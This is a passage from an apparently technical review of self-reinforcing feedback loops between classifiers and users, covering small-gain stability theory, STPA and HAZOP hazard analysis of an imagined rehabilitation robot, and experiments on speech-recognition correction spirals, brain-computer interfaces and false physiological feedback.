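The product of the two gains is 1.56 when both cross-links are 0.5, and 0.56 when both are 0.3. Because only the product matters, a strong link in one direction is harmless if the return link is weak enough. For example, cross-links of 0.8 and 0.1 give gains of 2 and 0.25, and a product of 0.5.

*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended the condition to any number of connected systems. If the gains are plain multipliers, as here, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of gains is below 1. A one-way chain of any length always meets it, because nothing returns to the start.

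The theorem needs a stricter kind of stability than coming to rest when undisturbed. Each system must be input-to-state stable, which means that a limited disturbance from outside can cause only a limited response. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives a pair that lacks this property:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

dx₂/dt = −x₂

Each variable returns to zero if the other is zero, and x₁ has no influence on x₂. Both decay to zero if they start at 1, but if they start at 2, x₁ becomes infinite after about 0.35 units of time, before x₂ has decayed enough to stop it. Testing each part with the other switched off would therefore miss the danger.

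A gain that is below 1 for errors of every size does not guarantee stability if it approaches 1 as the errors get larger. Dashkovskiy and colleagues construct two systems with such gains. Once both errors have reached 10, a constant outside push of only 0.0005 keeps them growing. Their theorem for gains of this kind therefore requires a safety margin.

As with a single loop, a pair that fails the gain test may still be stable. Suppose one of the cross-links is −0.5, so that one loop opposes the error it receives. The sizes of the gains still multiply to 1.56, but the errors now swing back and forth and shrink by about 22% a step. For linear systems, Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, therefore adds a second test that uses the timing of the response and can show that some loops are stable when the gain test cannot. Ponomarev also shows how to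 analyse nested loops by checking the innermost loop, replacing it with a single block whose gain is γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂), and then checking the next loop out.

### A rehabilitation robot with three loops

An imaginary robot helps people practise reaching after a stroke. The patient wears a motorised brace on one arm, and three loops run at different speeds.

- The movement loop compares the arm's position with a planned path many times a second and pushes the arm to make up the difference.
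- The effort loop reads muscle activity and facial expression about once a minute. Its classifier labels the patient "working", "tired" or "discouraged", and a program then decides how much help the brace may give.
- The retraining loop uses each week's recordings to train a new classifier and a new model of how the patient moves.

A patient frowns in concentration and reaches slowly. The classifier labels the patient "tired", and the effort program raises the level of help. The brace now does more of the work, so the arm reaches the target even if the patient hardly pushes. If the patient does push less, muscle activity drops. The classifier treats weak muscle activity as a sign of tiredness, so the label stays.

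The movement loop meanwhile appears to work better, because the arm follows the path more closely. By the end of the week, the recordings contain many minutes of weak muscle activity labelled "tired". If the maker trains on those labels, the next classifier will apply that label more readily. The new movement model, trained on the same recordings, learns that this patient contributes little to a reach, so it makes the brace push earlier. The next session therefore begins with too much help, even before the classifier has processed any muscle signals.

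All three loops are still working. The engineers responsible for movement see accurate reaching, the classifier engineers see labels that fit the muscle signal, and the training engineers see a model that fits its data.

Checking the loops in pairs would not help, as an example with invented gains shows. Suppose a lasting error of 1 in any loop produces an error of 0.6 in each of the other two. Any two loops are stable together because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. If the retraining loop introduces a bias of 1, it adds an error of 0.6 to each of the two faster loops. These loops also add to each other's errors, so each settles at 1.5 (the solution of e = 0.6 + 0.6e). Both errors enter the next week's recordings, so the next bias is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. If the faster loops did not affect each other, the next bias would be 0.72 and the error would fade. The test for networks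 also detects the problem, because the largest eigenvalue of the table of gains is 1.2, which is greater than 1.

The connected loops may belong to different organisations. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) warns software engineers about hidden feedback loops, in which separate systems influence each other only through the outside world. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model could change how another company's model trades. The rehabilitation patient might also use another company's exercise app that makes its exercises easier when it detects weaker reaching at home, and neither company's records would contain the whole loop.

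### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Engineers don't have gains for a robot that is still being designed, so they first look for the paths along which an error could travel. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed from her theory of accidents. In that theory, many accidents in complex systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed, as the parts of the rehabilitation robot do. The method has four steps.

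**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first list what the people involved stand to lose. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, include poor performance and social harm as well as injury. For the robot, the losses might include an injured shoulder, weeks of practice without recovery, and a patient who gives up. Analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the brace does work the patient could do. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the brace must give no more help than the patient needs.

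The analysts draw a control structure, which shows every controller, the actions by which it controls something, and the feedback it receives. They also write down each controller's process model, which is the set of assumptions it makes about what it controls. The therapist is at the top of the robot's diagram, followed by the retraining, effort and movement programs, with the patient's arm at the bottom. Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions*, University of York guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, recommends including the human operator in this structure. The patient is a controller too, because the patient decides how hard to push. The complete diagram shows that the movement program's pushing changes the muscle activity that the effort program uses as feedback. If each team drew only its own loop, they could easily miss this connection.

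**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask how each control action could create a hazard. The table lists their answers for the effort program's action "raise the level of help".

| How the action can be unsafe | Example on the robot |
|---|---|
| Absent when needed | A tired patient gets no extra help and strains a shoulder |
| Present when harmful | Help rises while the patient is merely concentrating |
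| Too early, too late or out of order | Help rises halfway through a reach and the brace jerks the arm |
| Too short or too long | Help stays high after the patient could manage alone |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe action. Help might rise for a concentrating patient because the training data contained few frowning people who were not tired. It might stay high because the effort program attributes weak muscle activity to the patient when the brace has caused it. The program receives no feedback on how much of each reach the brace performed, and the recordings used for retraining need this information too. The analysts can write a requirement for it without having measured anything.

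The retraining loop needs extra attention because it replaces part of another controller. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, adapted the method to systems in which one loop changes another. They sort such changes into four groups by how much an engineer can establish in advance. A change may have no effect on safety, select from options that are safe in all conditions, select from options that are safe only in certain conditions, or produce an option that nobody could assess at design time. A choice among three tested levels of help could belong to the second or third group. A classifier retrained every week belongs to the fourth, so someone has to assess each new version before the robot uses it.

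Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. For the vehicle, they identified 3 hazards, 45 unsafe control actions and 60 causal scenarios. In one scenario, which has no person in the loop, the vehicle correctly detects that a sensor has slowed down, but its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong. It therefore sets its speed too high, which makes the measurements worse.

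### Hazard-and-operability analysis for learned components

Hazard-and-operability analysis (HAZOP) is an older method from the chemical industry. A team of experts divides a plant into elements and combines each one with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to describe possible deviations, for example "no flow" in a pipe. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

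Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted this to systems with learned components. They applied the guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process of collecting data and training the model, and the inside of the model. They also added guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which covers interference by an attacker. Their example was an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an image-recognition model. At the system level, "no action" could lead to an erratic path when the camera supplied no data. At the training level, "wrong label" could lead to a model with low accuracy.

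On the rehabilitation robot, this method would probably find the false "tired" label at the system level and the one-sided recordings at the training level. Connecting the two is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words at different levels, but they acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that the matching works only in the ideal case. They also sketch a network of probabilities to link causes across levels, but its numbers are only illustrative.

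Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. But HAZOP is limited for analysing self-sustaining errors because it relies on the assumption that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. The robot's problem starts with a deviation, the false label, but after that the muscle signal really is weak and every program responds to it as intended. STPA is better suited to this part of the path because analysts use it to check whether a normal action is unsafe in a particular context. A team could still use HAZOP to list the errors that might start a loop and STPA to trace them through the loop.

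### What analysts have found in machine-learning systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump controlled by a learning program, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system and concluded that the method needed only a few adaptations. They turned these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE, for people with no training in system safety.

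Many of the causes they found lay outside the models. One common cause was missing feedback between teams, for example when developers use a dataset that another group had collected for its own purposes. The sepsis case also showed that the direction of control can depend on hospital policy. Doctors control how the alert is used if they may ignore it, but the alert constrains them if the hospital makes its use mandatory. For the rehabilitation robot, the direction of control similarly depends on whether the therapist can overrule the level of help.

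The insulin pump is the closest of the three to the systems discussed here, because its program chooses doses, the patient's body responds, and no person approves each dose. Rismani and colleagues analysed it with help from two researchers in the field, one of whom was developing such programs. They did not run the pump or measure a patient's response.

Their evaluation of the method was also limited. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the team checked them against published work and with experts. Four graduate students then tested a draft of the guideline, which led to clearer wording. Nobody compared the method with another one or counted how many hazards it missed. Diemert and Weber also analysed their example systems themselves, and they say they did not test whether different analysts would reach the same results. They propose a trial in which one group uses the original method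 and another uses theirs.

The work involved is another obstacle, but language models can reduce it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. From 20 groups of stakeholders they obtained 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they would not have expected was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas. They also found that their plan for monitoring the chatbot was naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would keep checking the dashboard.

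One remedy the model generated was a feedback loop in which users rate the chatbot's recommendations and the chatbot adapts to the ratings. This may well improve the recommendations, but it also adds a path by which an early mistake can return, so the analysts would have to update the diagram and repeat the analysis. Hong and colleagues' paper is a position paper with one worked example. It includes no user study and does not estimate how many of the 1,159 hazards were real or how many the model missed.

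Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested their software on analyses of real systems by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Agreement with earlier analysts is useful evidence that a model can do the routine work, but it can't reveal a path that those analysts overlooked. Such tools can also introduce hazards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to a hazard-analysis tool based on language models and found that someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description.

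There is little evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with a narrow trial of STPA to learn its costs and benefits. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

### Diagrams without gains, and gains that change

A control diagram can show that an error might travel from the brace to the muscle signal and on to the next classifier, but not whether the error grows along the way. In the two-loop example, the systems with cross-links of 0.3 and 0.5 have the same diagram, but only one of them is stable. These hazard analyses identify links that should be measured, but none included measurements of any of a loop's four links.

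Analysts may also overlook some unsafe actions or causes. Lesage points out that STPA has no criterion for when the list of these is complete, and that combining every action with every category quickly produces too many cases to manage. Splitting a large system into parts makes the work easier but may hide problems that arise only between the parts. The obvious way to split the rehabilitation robot is into its three loops, but this would cut the connections that carry errors from one loop to another.

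Measuring the gains one at a time can also be misleading. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) gives the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. The satellite remains stable if an engineer multiplies one channel's gain by any positive number and leaves the other alone. But it becomes unstable if one gain falls to 0.9 of its normal value while the other rises to 1.1. When both gains can vary independently, stability is guaranteed only if each stays between about 0.905 and 1.105 times its normal value. A 10% change is small compared with the differences expected between patients, or in the same patient from day to day.

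A patient may adapt when the maker connects the loops, like the cyclist who slows down to keep the robot coach's reading low, whereas the physical system in the satellite example stays the same. Gains measured at fixed levels of help, with the effort loop switched off, may therefore no longer hold once frowning brings more help. The maker needs to measure the gains again with all the loops running, for example by adding small random changes to the level of help, over a period that includes at least one round of retraining.

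## Experiments with speech recognisers and brain-computer interfaces

The gains in the rehabilitation robot example were invented, but speech recognition is one of the few fields where researchers have measured parts of such a feedback loop in people. People have been correcting recognisers aloud for decades, and researchers can compare how the same person says the same words before and after an error.

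A speech recogniser is a classifier that labels sounds with words. When it gets a word wrong, the speaker usually notices and tries harder to be understood. That effort is the user state in this loop, and it changes the sound of the next attempt. The change can make the speech harder to recognise, so that one error leads to another. The false label can't become true, since a traveller who asks for Boston does not start wanting to go to Austin because the recogniser misheard.

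### The cycle of recognition failure

*Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog* (Levow, 1998) gives an example of such a spiral. A user asks for the share price of AT&T, and the system gives the price of Hewlett-Packard. The user repeats the request and gets Data General, then repeats it again and gets Hewlett-Packard. When the user then asks for "American Telephone and Telegraph", the system replies "Excuse me?"

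Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998), in *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, proposed an explanation they called the cycle of recognition failure. After an error, people over-articulate by speaking more slowly, pausing more and pronouncing each sound more exactly. This helps human listeners, including people with impaired hearing. But a recogniser matches sounds against patterns from its training data, which at the time contained little over-articulated speech. The clearer attempt may therefore fit the patterns less well and produce another error, after which the speaker over-articulates again.

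Oviatt and colleagues staged recognition errors to measure the first half of this cycle. Twenty people used what they believed was a working system for conference registration and car rental. They tapped a field on a screen and spoke, and a hidden assistant supplied the response in about 0.4 seconds. A program inserted errors at random into a fifth of the utterances. The screen then showed only question marks, a similar phrase ("International Graphics" for "National Oceanographic") or an unrelated one ("Sport Coupe" for "Nancy Green"). Each person encountered 36 errors and had to repeat the words once or twice before the system accepted them.

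In about 638 pairs of utterances, the speaker used the same words before and after an error. In the repetitions, the number of pauses rose by 44% and their total length by 40%, while the speech between pauses lengthened by 8.5%. False starts, fillers and similar slips fell by 38.5%. Loudness rose by only 0.5%. The length of the utterance did not differ significantly between errors where the recogniser gave an absurd answer and those where it reported a failure.

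The frequency of errors mattered more. In earlier work by the same group, people lengthened their speech about equally whether 6.5% or 20% of utterances contained an error, but they pronounced words more clearly only at the higher rate. The effect of the system's actions on the user therefore depends on how often the system has already failed, so a test with few errors could miss part of the effect.

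The experiment tests how an action affects the user's state and how that state affects the signal. It does not test how the signal affects the next prediction, because no recogniser processed the speech and the program was set in advance for when a repetition would succeed.

### What follows an error in ordinary use

A field trial of SpeechActs, Sun Microsystems' telephone system for e-mail, calendars and stock prices, provided evidence about the next prediction. In *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialogue*, Levow analysed 7,752 utterances by 19 users. The recogniser failed on 16% of utterances that followed a correct recognition and on 44% of those that followed an error. All four links were active, because a real recogniser responded to real users and then processed what they said next.

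Levow attributes the rise to a change in speaking style. In 302 pairs of utterances with the same words, the corrections were longer and contained longer pauses. The change was larger when the system had acted on the wrong words than when it had failed to recognise any. This differs from the result of Oviatt and colleagues, perhaps because their users could see the error on a screen. Levow's thesis also explains that longer sounds caused trouble because recognisers of the time penalised a guess if its sounds lasted longer than their models predicted.

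The same figures could also arise if nobody changed their speech. Suppose that a quarter of phrases fail half the time, perhaps because they contain unusual names, and the rest fail one time in twenty. If users repeat each phrase until it works and then move on to a new one, the failure rate is 16% after a success and 44% after a failure, which matches Levow's figures. In this example, failure is more likely after a failure only because the phrase being repeated is probably a hard one.

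Separating the two explanations requires recordings of the same words in both speaking styles. For *On the Influence of Hyperarticulated Speech on Recognition Performance* (1998), Soltau and Waibel recorded 81 German speakers reading single words that recognisers often confuse, such as "Mut" (courage) and "Wut" (rage). In a second session, a program reported that it had confused one word with the other and prompted them to repeat it. They then ran a real recogniser on the recordings of 20 speakers who had been left out of its training data. It recognised 80.5% of the normal words and 74.7% of the corrections.

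The average hides large differences between people, as the results for the 20 test speakers show.

| Change in accuracy | Speakers | Normal speech | After a staged error | Lengthening of voiced sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worse | 12 | 81.9% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Slightly worse | 3 | 79.3% | 76.9% | 17.9% |
| Slightly better | 3 | 81.4% | 82.5% | 8.2% |
| Clearly better | 2 | 72.5% | 79.6% | 3.9% |

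The speakers who lengthened their sounds the most also lost the most accuracy. The eight speakers whose average pitch rose lost 10.5 percentage points, while the six whose average pitch fell lost 1.1. The normal session always came first, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to these losses. The experiment also never fed the recogniser's own errors back to the speakers, so it tested the links in the feedback loop one after another but not the complete loop.

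In these figures, a staged error raised the chance of failure on the next attempt by 5.8 percentage points. That gives a rough loop gain of 0.06 extra errors per error, or about 0.1 among the twelve worst-affected speakers. At such values, the extra errors caused by changes in speaking style die out almost at once, unless people exaggerate their speech more with each failure. Soltau, Metze and Waibel (2002), in *Compensating for hyperarticulation by modeling articulatory properties*, assert that people do, and that this produces even more errors.

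### Long chains of corrections

In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006) studied 39 students who used TOOT, a telephone service for train times with a working recogniser. Of the 2,328 turns in the data, 672 were corrections. Two of the researchers listened to every turn and judged whether the speaker was over-articulating.

Over-articulation was audible in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. The recogniser got 70% of the over-articulated corrections wrong, compared with 52% of the other corrections. Multiplying the 40-point difference in over-articulation by the 18-point difference in errors gives another estimate of the gain, about 0.07. This is close to the 0.06 from the German experiment, although the systems and languages differ. The estimate may still be too high, because the hardest phrases could have produced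 both the exaggerated speech and the errors.

Later corrections in a chain tended to go worse. The average error in the task information, such as the city or the time, was 43% in the first correction, 57% in the second and 63% in the third. It then fell to 51% before rising again, but few chains lasted that long. Speakers also talked more slowly, more quietly and at a higher pitch as a chain went on. But the researchers' ratings of over-articulation did not rise significantly with position in the chain, which is evidence against steady escalation. Easy phrases also drop out of a chain early because the recogniser gets them right, so the later positions contain mostly hard ones.

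The recogniser also failed for other reasons, since 41% of the corrections it got wrong did not sound over-articulated. The choice of words had a large effect. Word error was 45% when users repeated themselves, 72% when they paraphrased and 90% when they added information. Someone who stops repeating and explains more fully may therefore make the next prediction worse without pronouncing anything differently.

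The system's reply influenced that choice. When TOOT rejected an utterance and asked the user to repeat it, 59% of corrections were plain repetitions, compared with about a third after a misrecognition. *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs* (Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff, 2003) likewise links the wording of such replies to users' frustration. How the system acts on its predictions therefore affects the speech it has to recognise next.

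### A recogniser that did better on over-articulated speech

The strongest evidence against a general cycle comes from *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* (Vertanen, 2006). Twenty-four people with no experience of dictation read 42 sentences aloud, first without feedback and then to what they believed was a dictation program. In the second part, a tone signalled whether recognition had succeeded. After a failure, the program marked the wrong words in red and highlighted a word, a phrase or the whole sentence for them to repeat. The errors were the same for everyone and did not depend on what the person had said. Vertanen later ran three real recognisers on the recordings.

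People began to over-articulate before any error had occurred on a sentence. Their second readings were 18% longer than their first. Vertanen rated over-articulation on a scale from 0 to 2 without knowing which reading was which, and the rating rose from 0.09 to 0.58. The word error rate still fell from 22.5% to 18.5% in Dragon, a commercial dictation program, and from 19.9% to 18.9% in HTK, a research system. It barely changed in Microsoft's recogniser, from 31.3% to 31.1%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone was reading the sentences for the second time.

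When people had to repeat whole sentences up to three times, they over-articulated more, but error rates stayed about the same or fell. Vertanen also compared 698 pairs of utterances in which the same person said the same words normally and with over-articulation. HTK and the Microsoft recogniser did slightly worse on the over-articulated versions, while Dragon did slightly better. The sign of the loop gain therefore depended on the recogniser.

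All three recognisers did make more errors when people repeated a word or phrase on its own than when they spoke it within a sentence, and HTK became much worse. Recognisers use neighbouring words to decide between similar sounds, but Vertanen's test gave them none of the surrounding text. In this case, an error made the person's next input harder to recognise because the program prompted them for only a fragment. A designer could reduce this effect by giving the recogniser the rest of the sentence, even if people continue to over-articulate.

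The experiment covers the same links as Soltau and Waibel's, again with an open loop. The two differ in language, task and software, so comparing them doesn't show which feature makes a recogniser robust. Training data are a likely candidate, as Vertanen suggests that Dragon's may have included words spoken in isolation. Litman and colleagues cite signs that recognisers were becoming less vulnerable to over-articulation by the mid-2000s.

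### Speech to Siri and Alexa

Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but people still change their speech after an error. In *Prosodic differences in human- and Alexa-directed speech, but similar local intelligibility adjustments* (Cohn and Zellou, 2021), 53 people read sentences such as "The word is bat" to a recorded human voice and to the voice of Alexa, Amazon's assistant. In half of the trials, the voice said it was unsure which of two words it had heard. People then repeated the sentence more loudly, more slowly and at a higher pitch, and made the vowel more distinct from the one in the other word. They did this equally for both voices.

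They also spoke more slowly to Alexa overall. As in Vertanen's experiment, some of the change in the signal came from what people expected of the machine. In *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Segedin and Zellou (2022) tested such expectations directly by asking 23 students to judge, from the voice alone, how well a speaker would understand them. They rated Apple's Siri about 40 points lower than a human on a scale from 0 to 100.

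In the main experiments, Cohn and colleagues staged errors at a lower and a higher rate. People spoke more loudly to Siri than to the human voice, with a lower pitch and a smaller pitch range. Many of these differences developed during the session, and the error rate influenced them. The speech a recogniser receives may therefore have changed by the end of a bad session.

Some changes differed in direction between studies. Pitch was higher in speech to Alexa and lower in speech to Siri. Cohn and colleagues also list earlier experiments in which people became louder after an error and others, including Vertanen's, in which they became quieter. Slower or longer speech is the most consistent finding. Like Oviatt's experiment, the Siri and Alexa studies test the links from the system's action to the speech signal. Their staged replies did not depend on a recogniser.

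### Current recognisers and clear speech

Song, Rojas and Pycha (2025), in *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, tested how speaking speed affects Alexa's accuracy. Twenty-one people asked Alexa to spell 120 words, once at their normal speed and once faster. Alexa failed on about 19% of the analysed requests and did better at the normal speed. It showed no sign of adapting to a speaker's voice during the session. The result suggests that slowing down can help someone who normally talks fast, but nobody in the experiment spoke more slowly than normal, and participants moved on to the next word whether or not Alexa was right.

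*Phonological complexity, speech style, and individual differences influence ASR performance for Tarifit* (2026) tested a recogniser trained on Arabic with speech in Tarifit, a Berber language of northern Morocco. Deliberately clear speech gave more correct words and fewer complete failures than casual speech. The gain varied with the sounds in the word, and words that began with a doubled consonant remained difficult. Clear speech therefore improved recognition even in a language the recogniser was not trained on, whereas the cycle of recognition failure requires clear speech to make recognition worse.

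*You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) ran Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on 72 synthetic phrases, both unmodified and in several slowed or clarified styles. Error rates in all the styles were within 3% of each other, but the kind of error changed. In the unmodified speech, 71% of the wrong target words differed from the right word only by a single similar vowel, compared with less than 37% in the other styles. Slowing the speech led to slightly fewer wrong words, but those that remained were stranger, and users may well respond differently to strange errors.

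Current systems can still differ sharply on an unusual speaking style. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems on ordinary and whispered speech. All had error rates between 0.8% and 2.5% on ordinary speech. On whispers, four systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%. The comparison used only 16 whispered clips, but the gap was too large to be chance. The fault may lie in the component that decides whether anyone is speaking, before the system tries to identify any words.

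That component could also matter when a speaker pauses, although whispering is not a form of over-articulation. One of the systems normally ended a segment after 600 milliseconds of silence. Oviatt's speakers paused for less than 300 milliseconds per utterance on average, even after an error, so most of them would have stayed under this limit. Some of Vertanen's users paused for a long time between all their words, and such a system might split their corrections into fragments.

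Some newer designs deliberately ask for corrections. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a program to find the parts of a transcript that a cleaner repetition would probably improve. The program asks the speaker to repeat only those words, and a language model then fits the repetition into the transcript. The rest of the transcript provides context that Vertanen's recognisers lacked. This method reduced word errors by up to 24%. The tests used existing recordings of meetings and dinner parties, so they could not show how people would speak after an interruption.

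None of these recent tests measured how well a current recogniser handles a speaker's second attempt at words it has just got wrong. The older evidence that corrections are harder to recognise may no longer apply, but the newer evidence is too indirect to show that the problem has gone.

### Loss of control in brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity, usually recorded by electrodes on the scalp, into commands. A typical interface distinguishes two mental tasks, such as imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. Its classifier learns from recordings in which the user is fairly calm. Researchers have long suspected that errors start a cycle in which the device carries out the wrong command, the user feels a loss of control and becomes frustrated, and the frustration changes the brain signals so that they no longer resemble the training data.

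In 2011, Reuderink, Poel and Nijholt used a version of the video game Pacman to test whether a player's loss of control affects how accurately a classifier reads their brain signals. They disturbed the game during some periods so that players lost control of it. They trained classifiers on brain signals from normal play and compared the classifiers' accuracy in the normal and disturbed periods. Like the experiments with staged speech errors, this one tests how a machine's failure affects the next prediction, but the classifier's own mistakes did not cause the failures.

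One type of classifier, which used the drop in certain brain rhythms that accompanies a movement, was significantly more accurate during loss of control, which surprised the researchers. The improvement may have occurred because players pressed harder or concentrated more when they lost control of the game. Another type used brief voltage changes timed to the movement, and its accuracy did not change significantly with the same players and the same disturbance.

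In a 2015 experiment by Myrden and Chau, twelve able-bodied people learned to control a working brain-computer interface with two mental tasks of their own. They then used it to play a maze game in three sessions, regularly rating their fatigue, frustration and attention. Accuracy was 7% above average when frustration was moderate and 7% below average when fatigue was low, so users did not perform best when they were fresh and relaxed.

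All four links were active in this experiment, but Myrden and Chau measured frustration without controlling it, so they could not fully separate its causes from its effects. Errors cause frustration, and this alone should make frustrated periods look less accurate, but accuracy was higher at moderate frustration. Myrden and Chau suggest that some frustration may motivate people to try harder. If so, the loop contains negative feedback up to some level of frustration, because an error leads the user to produce a clearer signal. Twelve people are too few to establish that level, and the average is weak evidence about any one user.

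In 2017, Grissmann and co-authors looked for the source of the change in the brain by analysing recordings from a task that made people feel they had lost control of a machine. They found emotion-related activity that arose outside the brain's motor areas but affected the signals an interface would read from those areas. This supports the idea that a user's state affects the signal, and shows how frustration could interfere with a classifier. It does not show that accuracy falls, and the Pacman result is a reason not to assume that it does.

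A change in the signal can therefore help or harm the next prediction. Users may also learn to work around a classifier's faults, as people do with faulty muscle-signal decoders. A decoder that adapts to frustration would need to learn whether frustration helps or harms its predictions for its particular user and type of signal. If it filtered out every sign of frustration as interference, it could also remove the effects of the extra effort that was making the commands easier to decode.

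## Experiments on how a device's reading of a person changes that person

A brain-computer interface frustrates its user when it carries out the wrong command. A stress tracker only displays a reading, but seeing the word "stressed" may still affect its user. If people become what a device calls them, a false label can become true without any further action by the device. Researchers have tested how a device's actions affect the user's state mostly by giving people invented readings. In most of these experiments, the error did not come from a classifier, and the person's response did not affect what the device did next.

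A false reading can change what people report about themselves without changing their bodies or their performance. A device will detect this change if it relies on users' reports of how they feel, but not if it measures sweat or heartbeats.

### The word "stressed" next to a skin signal

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, gave 64 people feedback from a skin conductance sensor. They presented the signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or gave no interpretation. The interpretation significantly changed what people said about their emotions. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had access to hidden information about their feelings.

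Skin conductance rises with both excitement and distress, so either label could fit the same signal. The result may not extend to labels that are plainly wrong, such as "stressed" for someone who is half asleep. It also concerns reported emotion, which need not match any change in skin conductance. Still, the result means that a user's later agreement with a label is weak evidence that the label was accurate.

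A false signal has more influence if it is believable. Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues compared two kinds of sham feedback in *The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation* (2021). Standardised signals that resembled skin conductance and suited the situation influenced how people handled emotion more than sham signals based on their own changing pupil size did. Ehlers and colleagues advise against signals that behave unnaturally, because they irritate people and make them sceptical. People may therefore be least likely to change to match a classifier's errors when those errors are most absurd.

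The stated purpose of a tracker seems to matter less. In *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, Hollis (2018) had people use an automatic stress tracker during a maths exam. The instructions said the tracker was for reducing stress, said it was for accurate self-knowledge, or gave no purpose, and one version added a relaxation strategy. In a second study, people recorded their moods in a web app for 21 days, while a control group only filled in questionnaires at the start and end. Well-being did not differ significantly between conditions in either study. Three weeks of mood tracking did no measurable harm, but the users supplied the readings themselves and had no false label to conform to.

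### False heartbeats and real ones

Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, measured both what people reported and how their bodies responded. For a minute before each painful electric shock, 34 people listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was slower than their normal heart rate, the same, or faster.

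People rated the same shocks as more intense and more unpleasant after hearing the fast heartbeat than after the slow one, with effect sizes of 0.57 and 0.48 in standard deviations of the difference between conditions. But their real hearts beat more slowly during the fast sound, with an effect size of 0.36. Parrotta and colleagues had predicted this slowing, because the heart tends to slow when a person expects a threat and to speed up once the pain arrives.

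The same false message would therefore have opposite effects in different loops. Suppose a device overestimates the user's heart rate and plays the result aloud. If it then asks the user how much something hurts, it gets a higher answer, which seems to confirm that the user is in distress. If it instead measures the heart rate again, it gets a lower reading, which counteracts the original error.

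In a control experiment, 29 other people heard a sound unrelated to the heart. In the main comparison, their ratings of the shocks did not differ significantly between the fast and slow sounds. But they rated the shocks as somewhat more intense after the fast sound than after one that matched their heart rate, so some of the effect on pain may come from hearing any fast sound.

Other experiments found that people's bodies shifted toward the feedback they received. The review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* describes one in which people preparing to speak in public felt a heartbeat-like vibration 20% slower than their resting heart rate. They reported less anxiety and had lower skin conductance than a control group. The control group felt no vibration, so a slow rhythm may simply be soothing, whatever people take it to mean. *From Devices to Data and Back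 Again* (Cang, 2024) includes an experiment with 103 people in which a robot's imitation of breathing, felt through touch, altered their fear response.

The review also covers an experiment on fear of heights, in which people walked towards the edge of a flat roof 20 metres up while hearing a heartbeat. They were more anxious when the heartbeat was slow and loud or fast and soft than when it was slow and soft or fast and loud. Neither speed nor volume had a clear effect by itself, so a designer could hardly have predicted the result.

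The feedback may also have no effect on the body. In *Influence of alexithymia severity in the healthy population*, Ikarashi, Otsuru and colleagues (2025) showed 42 people a virtual hand that flashed red, supposedly in time with their hearts. The flashing stayed at 60 beats a minute for one group and rose to 90 or 120 for the others. The flashing had no overall effect on the variation between successive heartbeats, a common measure of stress.

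Ikarashi and colleagues emphasise that in the fastest condition, people who scored higher on "externally oriented thinking" showed a larger drop in this measure (a correlation of −0.69). But that condition had only 14 participants, and this was the only clear result among 27 correlations. One or two of that many tests would usually reach significance by chance, so the result justifies another experiment but is not yet evidence that some personalities are more prone to lock-in.

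### Sham sleep scores

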